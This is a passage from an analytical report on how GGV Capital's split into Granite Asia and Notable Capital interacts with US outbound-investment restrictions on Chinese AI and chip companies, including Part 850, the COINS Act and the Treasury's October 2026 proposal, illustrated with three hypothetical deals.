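The firm has not left China, however. Granite Asia's *What We Do* lists AI and robotics among its main interests, and the firm says it has backed the founders of the warehouse-robot maker Geek+, the electric-car company XPeng and Manycore. Many of these investments predate the split, but F4 Fund lists Granite Asia as the lead investor in a June 2026 funding round for LiblibAI, a Chinese company whose software generates images. If that is correct, Granite Asia was still making new investments in Chinese AI more than two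 years after the split. Its announcements mention no new stake in a Chinese chip or biotechnology company, but venture firms do not announce every investment.

### Notable Capital since 2024

Notable continues GGV's American business of investing in young software companies. It typically invests $10 million to $50 million in early-stage companies that already have customers, according to VCBeast. The best-known company it inherited from GGV was HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud computing. GGV first invested in HashiCorp in 2014, when it had five employees and a valuation of $30 million. HashiCorp went public in 2021 at a valuation of $14.5 billion.

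AI now features heavily in Notable's investments. F4 Fund's *GGV Capital Research* lists three AI companies among those the firm backed in 2025: Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents; and Wispr, which makes voice-dictation software. The sizes of these stakes are not public, but a firm of Notable's size could have bought only a very small part of Anthropic, by far the largest of the three.

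Notable also took over the funds that GGV had been raising when it split. AUM13F shows about $745 million in the ninth main fund, $190 million in its top-up fund and $124 million in the American early-stage fund. The first two total less than half of the $2 billion that GGV had sought in January 2023. Losing the Asian part of the plan could account for most of that gap, because GGV had meant to put roughly half of the money into the Americas and Israel. But it cannot explain the shortfall in the early-stage fund, which never included Asia and reached only about a third of its $350 million target. Unless the filings are incomplete, American investors were slow to commit even to a fund with no Chinese companies.

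## The US outbound-investment rules and how they apply to the two firms

GGV announced its split six weeks after President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. The two successors had been separate for nine months when the restrictions took effect in January 2025. Congress has since written them into law. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much stricter version, which is not yet in force.

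In Executive Order 14105, of 9 August 2023, President Biden declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies with military, intelligence and surveillance uses. He named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The order left the restrictions to the Treasury, which was told to ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and to make investors report others. After two rounds of public comment, the Treasury issued the regulations in November 2024 as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. Lawyers call them Part 850, after their place in the federal code.

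### What the current rules ban

Part 850 binds every "US person", which means US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, entities organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. It covers buying shares, forming joint ventures and making loans that give the lender a share of the profit or a board seat. The rules apply only if the company receiving the money is a "covered foreign person". This generally means a company that works on one of the listed technologies and either has its headquarters, legal registration or main place of business in China or is at least half-owned by Chinese people or entities.

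For AI developers, the text of U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) sorts deals by what the system is for and how much computation went into training it:

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule for a US investor |
|---|---|
| AI intended or designed solely for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned |
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |
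| AI trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| AI designed with a military or surveillance use among others, but not intended for it | Report |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Report |
| AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report |
| Any other AI | No restriction |

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word or word fragment of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion fragments would need about 8 × 10^22 operations, too few to require a report. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 2.7 × 10^24, and an investor would have to report the deal. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same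 text would exceed the threshold for a ban.

Every Chinese company that designs, makes or packages chips falls under the rules too. Investors may not fund advanced chip technology, such as powerful AI chips, chip-design software and most chipmaking equipment, and must report other chip investments. A deal that would otherwise only need to be reported is banned if the company is on the Entity List or the Treasury's list of military-industrial companies.

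Investors have 30 days after a deal closes to report it. They cannot claim ignorance of what the company did if a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed it. The rules exempt publicly traded shares, so Notable can keep its stake in Kanzhun and add to it. The rules also do not require anyone to sell investments that predate them, but buying more shares in a private company would count as a new deal.

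### Foreign funds, partners and pension money

The rules still cover a fund registered abroad if its general partner or investment adviser is a US person. The Treasury treats such a fund as a "controlled foreign entity", and the US person must report certain deals the fund makes and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent banned ones.

This probably matters for the old GGV funds. Notable's management company was still reporting shares in Chinese companies to US regulators in 2025, so some of those funds may well have an American adviser. If they do, the rules apply to their new investments even when a Granite Asia partner looks after the company. Granite Asia's registration with the SEC does not show that it is a US person, because foreign advisers can also register.

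The rules also bar a US person with a say in a foreign firm's decisions from directing or approving a deal that would be banned for an American investor. The firm can still make the investment if that person does not vote on it, recommend it, work on the documents, negotiate it or take part in any other way. Under Part 850, this restriction applies only to banned deals.

The rules cover a limited partner that puts money into a foreign fund it knows is likely to invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, if the fund then makes a banned or reportable deal. A limited partner is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million or gets a binding promise that the fund will not use the partner's money for such deals.

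The Treasury also exempted deals made under binding commitments that predate 2 January 2025. An American pension fund that promised money to GGV in 2021 can therefore keep paying that money in. The exemption is less likely to help a general partner that invests the money in a new Chinese company, since no earlier contract obliged it to make that investment.

The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violators can be fined up to $1 million, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The Treasury can also force an investor to undo a banned deal.

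The first penalty shows how the rules apply to a foreign fund with an American parent. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi, which also owns the start-up investor Plug and Play, could have made the deal legally by filing a form. It did not report the deal, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, more than twice the investment, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 but did not announce it until October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

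### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

Part 850 rested on a president's emergency powers, so a later president could have ended it. On 18 December 2025, Congress put the programme into statute by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three original sectors and lets the Treasury add more, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). It also extends the programme to other countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

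The Treasury published its plan for carrying out the act on 22 October 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851, though Part 850 would still apply to earlier conduct. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until the new rule takes effect, investors must follow Part 850.

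The biggest change for venture investors is that the proposal would ban investment in a covered foreign person that develops any AI system, regardless of its purpose or how much computation went into it. The proposal renames such a system a "super intelligence system", after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI was advancing too fast to identify advanced models by any single number. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

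The proposal would also extend the chip bans to high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on) and the optical parts used in AI data centres. It would add biotechnology as a new sector and ban investment in companies working on drug compounds and brain-computer interfaces, among many other areas. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) lists vaccines and antibodies among the products covered. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to begin by requiring reports on most of biotechnology to learn about the industry.

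The proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was "just the first step in a fairly long process", so the details may change.

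### Companies that move to Singapore

The Treasury also wants to widen the definition of a covered foreign person, and Rhodium Group links this to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. The American venture firm Benchmark Capital invested in Manus, which moved its legal base to Singapore. The Treasury looked into the investment but struggled to justify its review.

Part 850 covers a company that has moved its registration, headquarters and management out of China mainly if Chinese people or entities own at least half of it or control half the votes. A start-up that has sold large stakes to foreign investors can fall below that threshold even if the same founders run it and the same engineers work in China. Part 850 is also awkward to apply to a company that builds products on someone else's AI model, because such a company counts as an AI developer only if it does something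 like design work on the model or substantially modifies it.

The proposal would cover a company if a Chinese citizen or entity can direct its management, by contract or otherwise, or if its main business activities are in China. A start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore could therefore still be covered because of who runs it. That would close much of the gap, but investors would have to find out who controls a company, which is harder than checking a share register. It would also affect Singapore's appeal as a base for Chinese founders who want American investors.

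Granite Asia's own move to Singapore raises the question of whether the investor counts as American, while the Manus problem concerns whether the company receiving the money counts as Chinese.

### Three hypothetical deals

Suppose Notable Capital, a US person, wants to invest $10 million in a private Shanghai company whose software generates images. The company's model took 10^22 operations to train and has no military or surveillance use. Under Part 850, Notable could invest without notifying the Treasury. If the model had taken 10^24 operations, Notable would have to file a report, and above 10^25 it could not invest. Under the proposal, all three versions of the deal would be illegal. The change would probably affect Notable little, since it no longer presents China as one of its markets.

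If Granite Asia made the same investment from a fund whose general partner and adviser are both Singaporean entities, and no US person took part in the decision, Part 850 would not restrict the deal, however powerful the model. Neither Rhodium Group nor WilmerHale describes anything in the proposal that would change this. This is the clearest legal difference the split made, because GGV, as a Californian firm, would have had to comply.

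Under Part 850, a US person involved in the decision could approve the investment in the small image model, or in one that took 10^24 operations, without having to report either. For a model above 10^25, they would have to leave the decision to colleagues. Under the proposal, they would have to do so for every private Chinese AI deal. A partner of any nationality who joins the decision from an office in California also counts as a US person.

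The proposal would also require US persons at foreign firms to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. This would make little difference to AI investments, because almost all of them would be banned. It would matter more for ordinary chip companies, where an American partner at a firm like Granite Asia could still approve a deal but would have to report it personally. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate how firms handle recusals. In a small partnership, it may be simpler to keep US persons out of Chinese technology deals altogether.

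In the third case, an American pension fund commits $50 million to a new Granite Asia fund. Granite Asia names AI and robotics among its main interests and still invests in China, so the pension fund would struggle to claim it didn't know that some of its money might go to Chinese AI companies. If the Granite Asia fund then invested in a Chinese developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the pension fund would have broken the law, even though it had no vote on the investment. If the model was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, the pension fund would have to file a report.

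The pension fund would therefore want a written promise that Granite Asia would not use the fund's money for such deals. Granite Asia could give that promise and still make the investment with money from its Asian investors. If the final rule keeps this exception, American institutions could keep investing in Granite Asia under the stricter version too, but the promise would have to cover every private Chinese AI company.

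The House committee's warning that splits might put American money beyond the rules' reach was only partly right, because the rules do cover limited partners. But the promise applies only to the pension fund's own money, which still helps pay for the firm's offices and staff and adds to its standing.

### What the committee asked for

In its February 2024 report, the Select Committee recommended barring investment in companies on US government lists and restricting investment in whole sectors. Neither the current rules nor the proposal adopts the ban on investing in those companies in full. Under Part 850, being on a list matters only if the company also works in a covered technology, so investment in a polysilicon maker on a list, such as the Daqo subsidiary, would not be barred for that reason. The proposal adds the Pentagon's 1260H list but, as Part 850 does with its lists, uses it to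 ban deals that would otherwise only have to be reported.

The second recommendation has come closer to being met. Part 850 covers the whole Chinese chip industry, though for much of it investors only have to report their deals, and the proposed AI ban is close to what the committee wanted for AI.

Restricting investment in a sector, or in a use of its technology, can work where a list of companies fails. GGV first invested in Megvii before the US had put the company on any list, so a ban on investing in listed companies would have come too late. A ban on funding mass-surveillance AI would probably have applied from the start, and GGV's own memo about police customers would have made it hard for the firm to claim ignorance.

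The committee's inquiry can't have done much more than add to the pressure for the rules. Biden signed his order only three weeks after the letters to GGV and the other firms, but the Treasury published a detailed outline of the planned regulations on the same day as the order. Officials must have started that work well before the letters went out.

The committee can much more credibly claim credit for the COINS Act, which Rhodium Group says it "catalyzed". In the act, Congress cites China's military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses as its reasons for restricting investment, and the committee had made the same three complaints about the companies that GGV and the others backed. The inquiry probably helped make the case for the act, but it was only one part of the committee's work on China, and the act mostly builds on a programme that the Treasury was already running.

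### Whether the rules make a difference

In the programme's first 21 months, venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals sent the Treasury about 100 reports of chip and AI investments, which shows that Americans were still investing in these industries. The rate of about 57 reports a year happens to match the yearly average of Chinese AI deals with American investors that CSET counted between 2015 and 2021. The two figures measure different things, because the reports include chip deals and leave out both banned investments and AI deals below the thresholds.

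Nobody knows how many deals the rules have prevented, because investors don't report the ones they abandon. There may also have been more violations than the one that led to a fine. The Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that investors may have failed to report or that may have been illegal, and its *Outbound Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* says that a violation "will not necessarily lead to a civil penalty".

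The main objection to the rules is that other investors will replace the Americans. CSET doubted from the start that screening would do lasting harm to Chinese AI, because so much of the sector's investment already came from China. The Treasury answers that American investment is "often more valuable" than the capital alone, because it brings help and reputation. If so, Chinese companies are worse off when American investors leave, even if others replace all the money.

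That answer is persuasive for a start-up that would otherwise have to rely on a regional government fund, but much less so for one that can turn to Granite Asia, whose partners have long experience at GGV and which has backing from Asian governments. The rules can keep American partners and money out of the firm's Chinese AI deals while the companies still get most of what GGV used to provide.

The US could close this gap only with help from other governments. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use trade deals to press its partners to adopt similar investment controls, partly because American firms will complain about foreign rivals that face no such limits. If Singapore adopted such controls, they could restrict Granite Asia's Chinese investments regardless of who made the decisions or where the money came from.
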